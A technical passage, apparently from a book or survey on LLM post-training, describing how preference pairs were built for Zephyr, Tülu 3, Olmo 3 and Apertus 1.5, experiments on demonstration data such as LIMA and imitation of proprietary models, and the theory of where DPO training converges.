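Zephyr went through SFT before training on preference pairs. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, the set of dialogues in which ChatGPT wrote both sides. After training on all 1.47 million dialogues, the model made capitalisation errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The group corrected the capitalisation and filtered the set to about 200,000 dialogues. SFT proved essential, because the model performed terribly when the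 group ran DPO directly on the base model.

The finished Zephyr model scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times the size and trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. Each of Zephyr's training runs took only a few hours on 16 GPUs and needed no human ratings. But GPT-4 graded MT-Bench and had also scored the answers in UltraFeedback, so Zephyr was in effect trained on its grader's preferences. The comparison shows that a model's ratings can replace human ratings if the aim is to score well with a similar model, but it is weaker evidence about what people would prefer. Zephyr remained much worse than the leading closed models at mathematics and programming, and the group did not address safety.

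### Tülu 3: a bigger pool that includes the model in training

In 2024 Lambert and colleagues expanded this procedure for Tülu 3. For each prompt they picked four models at random from a pool of 22 and had each write an answer. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Like the Zephyr group, they used the answer with the highest average as the better one and a random answer with a lower average as the worse one. The table gives invented ratings for the sky question.

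| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Long and correct | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.00 |
| Wrong | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |

Because the four aspects count equally, the wrong answer gets credit for keeping to two sentences. The order also depends on how the judge interprets each aspect. If GPT-4o gave the admission only 1 for truthfulness because it states no facts, the admission's average would drop to 2.00. It would then rank below the wrong answer, a ranking that OpenAssistant's guidelines ruled out.

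The choice of judge made little difference in the team's tests. When five model judges rated the same 10,000 prompts and answers, the models trained on their ratings averaged between 56.6 and 57.3. The model trained on GPT-4o's ratings did slightly better than the others, but the team chose GPT-4o mainly because it was easy to use, cheap and fast.

The main addition was answers from the Tülu 3 model as it stood after SFT, which supplied one of the answers for some prompts. Researchers call answers from the model in training on-policy and answers by other models or people off-policy. If Tülu 3 had written the page-long answer about the sky and the short one had been chosen as better, the pair would correct a habit the model actually had. The team found that including on-policy answers raised the average score. Even so, of the pairs made from reused SFT prompts, 96,911 were entirely off-policy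 and 19,444 included an on-policy answer.

Another 20,000 pairs, meant to teach the model to follow exact instructions, needed no ratings. The team took a prompt with its SFT answer and had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt to relax one requirement. The SFT answer became the preferred answer to the original prompt, and an answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected one. For the sky question, GPT-4o might drop the words "in two sentences", and the new answer might run to a page. That answer may be accurate and well written, so the pair isolates the broken requirement. These pairs improved the IFEval score and the overall average. The team also tried preference pairs from its persona-based mathematics and programming prompts but left them out because they did not improve the targeted scores.

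A check on a different set showed that a "chosen" answer can be better than its alternative and still break the prompt's instructions. The team added requirements to existing prompts, ran more than 66,000 of them through the usual rating procedure, and used a program to check whether each chosen answer met the requirements. Only about 26,000, or roughly two in five, did. Adding only the verified pairs raised the IFEval score by one point and slightly lowered the average, so the team kept a set of unverified ones. Because verification had removed most of the pairs, the test cannot separate the effect of correct answers from the effect of having fewer pairs.

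The final mixture had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion one. The larger model's mixture added about 83,000 prompts from user conversations not used in SFT, and left out the pairs with relaxed requirements.

The team also changed the DPO loss to deal with length. A judge may favour longer answers, and standard DPO can add to the problem because it works with the probability of a whole answer. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 40-token answer gains 0.4 in total and a 300-token answer gains 3. Length-normalised DPO divides each total by the number of tokens in the answer, written $|y|$:

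$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\rho(y_c)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\rho(y_r)\right)$$

As in the standard loss, $\rho(y)$ is the trained model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. Both answers in the example then gain 0.01 per token. In trials with UltraFeedback on an early checkpoint that averaged 55.7, standard DPO lowered the average to 55.2, while the best length-normalised run raised it to 57.3. This comparison favours the normalised version, because the team tried several settings for it and only one for standard DPO. Other normalised settings did much worse, with one lowering the average to 46.8.

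### Dolci: making the rejected answers worse

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first updated the Tülu 3 procedure with GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models in the pool. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 55.4 on nine benchmarks when trained on the new pairs, compared with 55.5 when trained on the older pairs made for OLMo 2.

The team suspects that the newer models were too good. If four strong models answer the sky question, all four may give a correct two-sentence explanation, and the judge can only choose between phrasings. The team therefore lowered the quality of the rejected answers in two ways. Including answers from weaker models in every set raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer, such as the wrong one about the sky, raised it to 57.4.

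This reverses the choice of the Zephyr group, which avoided the lowest-scoring answer to keep the task hard. The models available at the time help explain the difference. In 2023 they varied a lot in quality, so even a random lower-scoring answer was often clearly worse. By 2025 developers had to add bad answers on purpose.

The team made other pairs without a judge. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote the chosen answer, and Qwen3-0.6B, with about a fiftieth as many parameters, wrote the rejected one. This follows delta learning, the idea that a pair's usefulness depends mainly on the gap in quality between its answers and much less on how good either one is.

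After SFT, the team trained its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, further on demonstrations by Qwen3-32B, and its performance got worse. The team concluded that the model had learned nearly all it could from imitation, so it paired the same answers with worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs improved the model. A possible explanation is that SFT makes a model copy everything in an answer, including features that are no better than its own habits. In a pair, features common to both answers partly cancel out, so the model learns more from the differences between stronger and weaker reasoning.

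Preference training on such pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter Think model's score on AIME 2025 from 66.2 to 70.7, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9. Its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6. The team used model size in place of a judge partly because rating answers from a pool requires many different models, and few open models write out their reasoning.

Without comparing the answers, nobody can be sure that the chosen one is better. For example, Qwen3-0.6B could easily explain correctly why the sky is blue, and a model trained on that pair would then mostly learn differences of style. The team filtered the chosen answers for unsuitable topics and mentions of other developers but did not filter the rejected ones, reasoning that their mistakes could make the contrast more useful. Model size is a particularly doubtful guide for the roughly 12,000 safety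 prompts in the Think set, since a more capable model does not necessarily give the safer answer.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without visible reasoning, the team combined both methods. The average score was 57.6 with only the pairs based on model size, 57.4 with only the improved judged pairs, and 60.4 with both. About two-thirds of the combination's gain over the size-based pairs came from one benchmark, BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The two methods may well complement each other, but the average makes the benefit look more general than it was.

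The final set for Instruct has about 260,000 pairs, of which 10,000 come from conversations with several turns. To make these, a model added follow-up requests to an existing prompt or wrote related questions to serve as earlier turns. For example, a conversation about the blue sky might continue with a question about red sunsets. The two conversations in a pair are identical up to the last answer, so earlier turns don't affect which one is better. The last answers came from a stronger and a weaker model, either GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or the two Qwen models.

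In tests with the size-based pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while the score on an earlier AIME competition was still rising at that point, so the team tuned the number of pairs. It was also hard to predict which prompts would help, and adding more programming prompts lowered the programming scores. The team eventually made nine mixtures by hand and picked the one that scored best.

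Dolci's chosen answers also tended to be longer than the rejected ones, because larger models write longer answers and model judges tend to prefer longer ones. In a fifth of the pairs in the judged set, the chosen answer was longer by at least 538 tokens, and in a fifth of those in the size-based set, by at least 564. A model trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers as well as better ones. The Tülu 3 team had adjusted the loss to account for length, but the Olmo team also changed the data. In the chat and multi-turn parts, it kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. For example, it would remove a pair in which Qwen3-32B wrote 250 tokens about the sky and Qwen3-0.6B wrote 60.

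The team applied the limit only to conversation because longer answers are useful for reasoning tasks. The limit still lowered scores on mathematics tests after DPO, but the team accepted this because its members almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models. The limit also helped in the next stage, reinforcement learning, after which models that started from the length-controlled version did better than those that started from a higher-scoring but wordier one. The team guesses that a concise model makes better use of the space when answers are capped at about 8,000 tokens, as they were during that stage.

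### Preference pairs in current open models

Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent open work on reasoning models had left out preference pairs, because developers saw preference training as a way to match people's tastes rather than improve ability. OpenThoughts3, for example, used only SFT. SmolLM3, a small open model, used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus 1.5, a more recent fully open model, on July 24, 2026, according to CSCS (2026). Its technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes training on preference pairs at the end, after reinforcement learning, whereas Olmo 3 does this before. The team took only the prompts from Dolci's preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct. It then collected new answers from a pool of models, scored the answers using written rubrics, and made new pairs from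 them.

The 70-billion-parameter model was trained first on this fixed set and then with online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge model labels them. The 8-billion-parameter model had only the online stage. Online DPO takes more computing power than ordinary DPO. Eight of the 24 computing nodes used for the smaller model ran only the judge, as did 16 of the 144 used for the larger one.

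Both online runs covered about 243,000 prompts, or nearly one pass through Dolci's set. If the sky question were among them, Apertus would write its own explanations and the judge would compare those. The rejected answer would then be one that Apertus wrote at that point in training, not a worse one from Qwen3-0.6B.

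## Experiments on demonstration data: number, source and content of the answers

Researchers measure how much the choice of demonstrations matters by fine-tuning copies of one base model on different sets. Much of the best-known work dates from 2023 and 2024, when base models were far weaker and demonstration sets far smaller than they are now. People still cite its conclusions, and later experiments have supported some of them and narrowed others.

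### How many demonstrations a model needs

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 400 from Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites), 200 from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 from a collection of academic tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers had a similar style. From Stack Exchange, for instance, the researchers used only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any written in the first person.

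Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. The workers tended to prefer LIMA to a model that Zhou and colleagues had made by fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations. This comparison is the most informative here because the other models had different base models.

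Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in base training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Removing the filters for quality and style lowered the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's original training data contained no multi-turn conversations, and adding 30 of them raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%.

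However, the tests mostly measured whether people liked a chat answer, and members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts after considerable contact with the colleagues who wrote the training prompts.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from the training part of GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the copy trained on solutions got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems using the LIMA paper's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84% of the time and the other less than 1%. A judge that favours a chatty explanation even when the answer is wrong could easily make 1,000 examples look sufficient.

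The researchers also sorted the mistakes by type. Mistakes of format mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but mistakes of reasoning kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Across mathematics, programming and questions that need several steps, accuracy $P$ rose with the number of demonstrations $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ differs by task and model. If $b$ were 5, for example, ten times as many demonstrations would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The pattern can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, and the experiments went no further than 10,000 examples.

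Larger sets have continued to help since then. In late 2024 the Tülu 3 team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on samples of different sizes from its 939,000 demonstrations. The average score was still rising at the full size, though the TruthfulQA score fell as the set grew. When the team left out only the mathematics demonstrations, the GSM8K score dropped from 76 to 64, while most scores outside mathematics hardly changed. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that scores on reasoning tests rose as they increased the number of demonstrations from 316 to 31,600. They then built OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million demonstrations, which produced better models than two hand-curated sets of about 1,000 hard problems in the spirit of LIMA.

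A dataset can be enlarged by collecting more answers to each question instead of more questions. Guha and colleagues got similar results with many questions that had one answer each and with fewer questions that had 16 answers each. But Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, found a limit to this when they trained agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. More attempts at the same tasks stopped helping somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 demonstrations. Performance kept improving when a model rewrote the tasks from their smallest source in thousands of different ways, although the underlying problems were the same.

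Results on the variety of sources conflict. Zhou and colleagues got better answers from the varied questions of Stack Exchange than from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Guha and colleagues found that the two best sources of programming questions averaged 41.3, against 36.4 for the best 16. Adding lower-ranked sources brings in variety but also weaker questions, and in their experiments the loss of quality outweighed the gain in variety.

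Does all this refute the superficial alignment hypothesis? Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute comes from its vague terms. They replace the number of examples with the amount of information needed to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

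$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

which is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program might contain a compressed prompt, compressed demonstrations for further training or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find.

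A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72% on GSM8K. On their own, the three base models in the study scored between 3% and 30%. A program of around 150 kilobytes brought the Olmo model to 78%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. The last few points may therefore need far more information than the first fifty, which would explain how Zhou and colleagues could succeed with 1,000 examples while Raghavendra and colleagues kept finding gains from more.

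This makes the debate clearer, but it also weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial, so it is hard to see what result would count against the hypothesis. Some of their results seem to conflict with the idea that post-training teaches only a manner of answering. The best GSM8K score they could get from SmolLM3 was 58% before post-training and 83% after. Post-training had included GSM8K's training problems, which may account for part of the rise.

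The claim about manner has held up better. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that inserting a few stylistic words, such as "Sure", into a base model's output narrows its range of continuations to roughly that of a chat model. A developer can therefore make a base model sound like an assistant with very few demonstrations, but will probably need many more to make it solve harder problems.

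### Whether imitating a stronger model transfers its ability

After Alpaca and Vicuna appeared in early 2023, many people concluded that open models could cheaply catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT.

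Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to 255 prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But scores on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving stayed flat or fell. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31% on this test.

| Demonstrations | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
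|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The broad mix did teach the models ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same question was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model set out the differences between two machine learning algorithms as neatly as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have been unlikely to notice the error.

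*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* concludes that open developers should work on better base models, since a larger base model improved scores far more than extra imitation data did. That advice has held up, but "false promise" was too broad. The table already contains an exception, because about 6,000 demonstrations of one narrow task closed much of the gap to ChatGPT on that task.

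In 2025 imitation produced large gains in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's second round of SFT, without any reinforcement learning of their own. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) quotes a DeepSeek comparison in which a distilled model averaged 71.6 and a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.5. The French company Mistral found a much smaller gap with a 24-billion-parameter model, 60.7 against 58.9. In both cases the distilled model benefited from reinforcement learning that the developer had already done on the teacher.

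Guha and colleagues got similar gains with public data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an existing chat model, on OpenThoughts3, with no other training. Its average score over 12 tests rose from 24 to 55, and its AIME 2025 score rose from 8 to 53. DeepSeek's distilled model of that size averaged 43.

Four things had changed since 2023. The new demonstrations were narrow, covering mathematics, programming and science rather than everything people ask ChatGPT. They also showed the teacher's working at length, so a student could copy the method of solving a problem as well as the form of the answer. There was far more data. An Olmo 3 SFT set, much of which comes from OpenThoughts3, has over a hundred times as many tokens as the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. The base models used as students were also much better. No experiment has separated these four causes, and I doubt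 that any one of them would have been enough on its own.

Mathematics and programming answers are also easy to check, but Guha and colleagues found little benefit from removing the wrong ones. Students trained on maths answers that a GPT model had verified averaged 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random selection of the same size and 41.9 for the whole unfiltered set, which was twice as large. Filters for programming and science answers gave no clear gain over using everything either. Perhaps a long solution with a wrong final answer still contains many useful steps, or perhaps the check mostly removes the hardest problems. Checkable answers matter more for measurement, because a fluent wrong answer scores nothing on AIME. These gains therefore can't come from style alone in the way that crowd workers' approval could.

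Despite its gains elsewhere, the OpenThoughts model scored lower than the model it started from (10.2 against 12.7) on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which often call for specialist knowledge. This fits the older finding that imitation adds little factual knowledge.

Demonstrations can also make later training possible. When Raoof and colleagues ran reinforcement learning directly on Qwen3-8B, its average on three agent tests rose only from 2.7 to 3.6, presumably because a model that almost never completes a task gets almost no successes to learn from. A copy first fine-tuned on another model's attempts started at 15.1 and reached 21.7 after reinforcement learning.

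### Whether the strongest model is the best teacher

*Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) challenged the assumption that the highest-scoring model is the best teacher. The study gave the same instructions to different teacher models and trained the same student models on each set of answers. Because it measured success by win rates from model judges, it leaves open whether the better teachers improved the students' abilities or only their style.

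Guha and colleagues had three reasoning models answer the same questions, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples from each, and compared the results on tests with right answers. With mathematics questions as training data, the student averaged 44.2 when QwQ-32B was the teacher, 41.6 with DeepSeek R1 and 30.6 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. With programming questions, the averages were 44.2, 42.3 and 29.0. Yet R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B on several of the same tests, by 23 points on one set of science and engineering entrance questions. Despite its lower average, the student trained on R1's maths answers did better at programming than the one trained on QwQ-32B's.

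Raoof and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models. Each teacher attempted the same mix of computer tasks, and the team trained a separate Qwen3-8B student on 10,000 records of each teacher's attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks each student completed.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
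| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GLM 5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM 4.7 (compressed) | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| GLM 4.6 (compressed) | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

GPT-5.3-Codex, from OpenAI, was the best of the five models at these tasks but clearly the worst teacher. The top three teachers are too close to rank because each score has a standard error of one to two points. The team chose GLM 4.7, an older model from Z.AI, which came first when every benchmark counted equally.

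Neither study establishes why. OpenAI generally hides its models' full reasoning, so the records from GPT-5.3-Codex may have contained its actions without the full reasoning behind them. A very capable model may also finish in a few steps and leave out the searching and correcting that a weaker student needs to see. Raoof and colleagues found some evidence for this second explanation. They got their best student from GLM 4.7's data by removing attempts of fewer than five turns, and the benefit remained when they kept the total number of tokens equal. Some teachers may also write more like the student, which would make their answers easier to imitate.

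These results do not show that weak models make good teachers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus did badly, although preference training can sometimes use answers that are too poor for SFT. It is sensible to test several capable teachers on a small scale first, since each of Raoof and colleagues' test runs took about 160 GPU-hours, far less compute than generating a full dataset from the wrong model.

The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of teacher. When the same team kept GLM 4.7 as the teacher and tried 95 ways of producing tasks, the students' scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to about 32%.

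### Demonstrations of facts the model doesn't know

A teacher with more knowledge than the base model can cause a different problem. Suppose a demonstration asks who designed a small town's railway station and gives the architect's name. If the base model has already learned the name, SFT trains it to report information it has. Otherwise, SFT still raises the probability of that name, even though the model has learned nothing that supports the answer. After many such examples, the model may learn more generally to give names confidently, even when it has not learned the right ones. Gudibande and colleagues cite several researchers for this argument and conclude that developers may want to avoid imitating models with more knowledge than their own.

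In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues tested the argument with factual questions that a model had to answer from memory. They varied the share of demonstrations whose facts the model did not already know. The model learned those demonstrations more slowly than the others, and it made up more answers as it learned them. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm, because by then the model had learned most of the familiar facts but few of the unfamiliar ones. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites other work from 2024 to support the same view that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes hallucination worse.

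The fall in Natural Questions scores after training on ChatGPT's answers is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the fall to the difference between long conversational answers and the short ones the test requires. Their models also improved when trained on short factual answers from ChatGPT, some of which must have been new to a 7-billion-parameter model.

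Fine-tuning can also improve factual answers without supplying the facts being tested. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after their Llama 3 model's stated cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained nothing about those events, it answered 32% correctly. The base model had probably learned, or could guess, more about the events than its cutoff suggested, and needed practice in producing the answers. A higher score on a factual test is therefore weak evidence that a model learned new facts from its demonstrations.

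The argument applies less to reasoning demonstrations, which may be another reason they have worked so well. A solution to an algebra problem mostly uses rules that appeared many times in the student model's earlier training, even if the student could not have combined them that way. Answers about obscure people, places and publications are riskier, and a developer who takes them from a much larger teacher model usually has no record of which ones the student has already learned.

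### Mixing web text back in

SFT can also make a model worse at things it could do before. One remedy is to mix some of the original training text into the fine-tuning data, which is called replay. Gudibande and colleagues suggested in 2023 that replay might prevent the losses they had seen, but they did not test it.

With their 1.9-billion-parameter Index model, Li and colleagues tried a version of SFT in which text from base training made up 40% of the tokens. They also tested whether to keep the optimizer state, the running averages of past updates that training software uses to set the size of the next update. The table gives scores out of 3 on their own set of prompts.

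| Kind of prompt | SFT | SFT with optimizer state | SFT with optimizer state and replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 1.70 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Knowledge | 1.90 | 2.19 | 1.94 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.39 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Open questions | 2.06 | 1.50 | 2.35 |
| Writing | 1.94 | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Riddles | 1.77 | 1.72 | 1.82 |
| Overall | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.93 |

The last two columns differ only in the use of replay. Replay raised the overall score and the team adopted it, but it lowered the scores for instructions, knowledge and mathematics. The overall gain depended on open questions, where the score rose by more than the other five rows' changes combined. Without that row, the version without replay would have scored slightly higher. The gain on open questions is also hard to interpret, because keeping the optimizer state had sharply lowered that score and replay may partly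 have reversed the drop. The team did not test replay on its own. Its results suggest that web text helps a small model stay fluent in open-ended writing but makes it somewhat worse at tasks with definite answers.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found, more surprisingly, that replaying pre-training data improved performance on the fine-tuning task itself. They trained models of 150 million parameters on web text and then on four million tokens of one kind of target data, keeping the total amount of training fixed, and measured how well each model predicted new examples of that kind. With instruction data from FLAN, a model trained with the right amount of replay did as well as one without replay would have done with 1.87 times as much target data. The figure was 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

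These models were too small to answer test questions, so the researchers also fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Replay improved accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by 2%. The researchers did not have Meta's original training data, so they used public substitutes. For web navigation they used ordinary chat demonstrations, because the starting model had already been post-trained.

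Replay helped most when the target data was rare in base training. When Kotha and Liang moved three-quarters of the target data into base training, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm. Developers now put a good deal of instruction data into base training, as Li and colleagues did with Index and the Olmo team did with Olmo 3. So replay probably helps ordinary chat less than the FLAN result suggests, and it is more likely to be worth trying for a language or skill that was rare in the base model's training data.

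## What a preference pair teaches, in theory

In theory, SFT trains a model to match its demonstrations. If 60% of the demonstrations for some kind of prompt use bullet points, an ideally trained model will use them 60% of the time. It is less obvious where training on preference pairs leads, because each pair contains one answer to move towards and one to move away from. Several groups have worked out where DPO would lead under simplifying assumptions, and their results help explain why researchers disagree about how good each answer in a pair needs to be.

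### How one pair changes the model

In DPO, the shift in an answer's probability from the reference model's serves as its implicit score:

$$\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive shows what one training step does with a pair. The step moves the model's parameters in this direction:

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_r)-\hat r(y_c)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\Big]$$

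Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest, so the bracket pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ gives wrongly ranked pairs the most weight. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.88 when the rejected answer leads by 2, and 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2.

"Wrongly" here refers only to the scores, which measure changes since the start of training. Every pair therefore begins at 0.5, even if the reference model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability than the chosen one.

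An answer can also appear in several pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that its probability rises if it wins more often in the data than the model's scores predict, and falls if it wins less often. For example, an answer that wins 70% of its comparisons will lose probability if the scores predict 80%. The probabilities stop changing when the predictions match the data.

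### Where training would end

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out that resting point for a simple case. For a given prompt, chosen answers come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and rejected answers come independently from another, $\pi_l$. A pair with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected then has probability $\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$, and the reverse pair has probability $\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. When these two answers meet, the odds that $y$ wins are

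$$\frac{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')}{\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the implicit scores predict odds of $e^{\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')}$. The DPO loss is lowest when the predicted odds equal the actual odds for every two answers. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}=\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(y')}{\pi_l(y')}$$

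This can hold for all answers only if $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ differ by a constant. Dividing by $\beta$ and removing the logarithms gives the ideal trained model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

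Suppose bullet points appear in 30% of the reference model's answers, 60% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, and that the answers are otherwise alike. With $\beta=1$, answers with bullet points get a weight of $0.3\times 0.6/0.2=0.9$, and plain answers get $0.7\times 0.4/0.8=0.35$. The trained model then uses bullet points $0.9/1.25=72\%$ of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula squares both ratios, so the weights become 2.7 and 0.175 and the share rises to about 94%. In both cases, the trained model uses bullet points more often than the chosen answers do.

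If the rejected answers come from the reference model instead, $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta=1$ the two cancel, leaving $\pi_w$, so the trained model's rate is exactly 60%. The same calculation works for any trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as an apology or a wrong fact.

### A target or a direction

Pan and colleagues emphasise the case that ends at 60%. They conclude that the chosen answers largely determine the result, and that a model can't reasonably be expected to become much better than the chosen answers it trains on. The same formula also supports another reading, that the difference between chosen and rejected answers sets a direction and the model can move beyond both in that direction. The table applies the formula to a reference model that uses bullet points 30% of the time.

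| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 72% | 94% |
| 60% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 42% | 56% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 49% | 68% |

When the chosen and rejected answers use bullet points equally often, the model learns nothing about them, however common they are. In the last row, both the chosen and rejected answers use them less than the model already does. SFT on the chosen answers would lower the model's share to 20%, but DPO raises it to 49% or more. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme version of this with bold headings. After training to prefer three headings to two, a model that had averaged about six wrote 81.

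In the fourth row the chosen answers are no different from the model's own. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, study this case and solve the formula backwards, to find which rejected answers would lead to a desired model:

$$\pi_l(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

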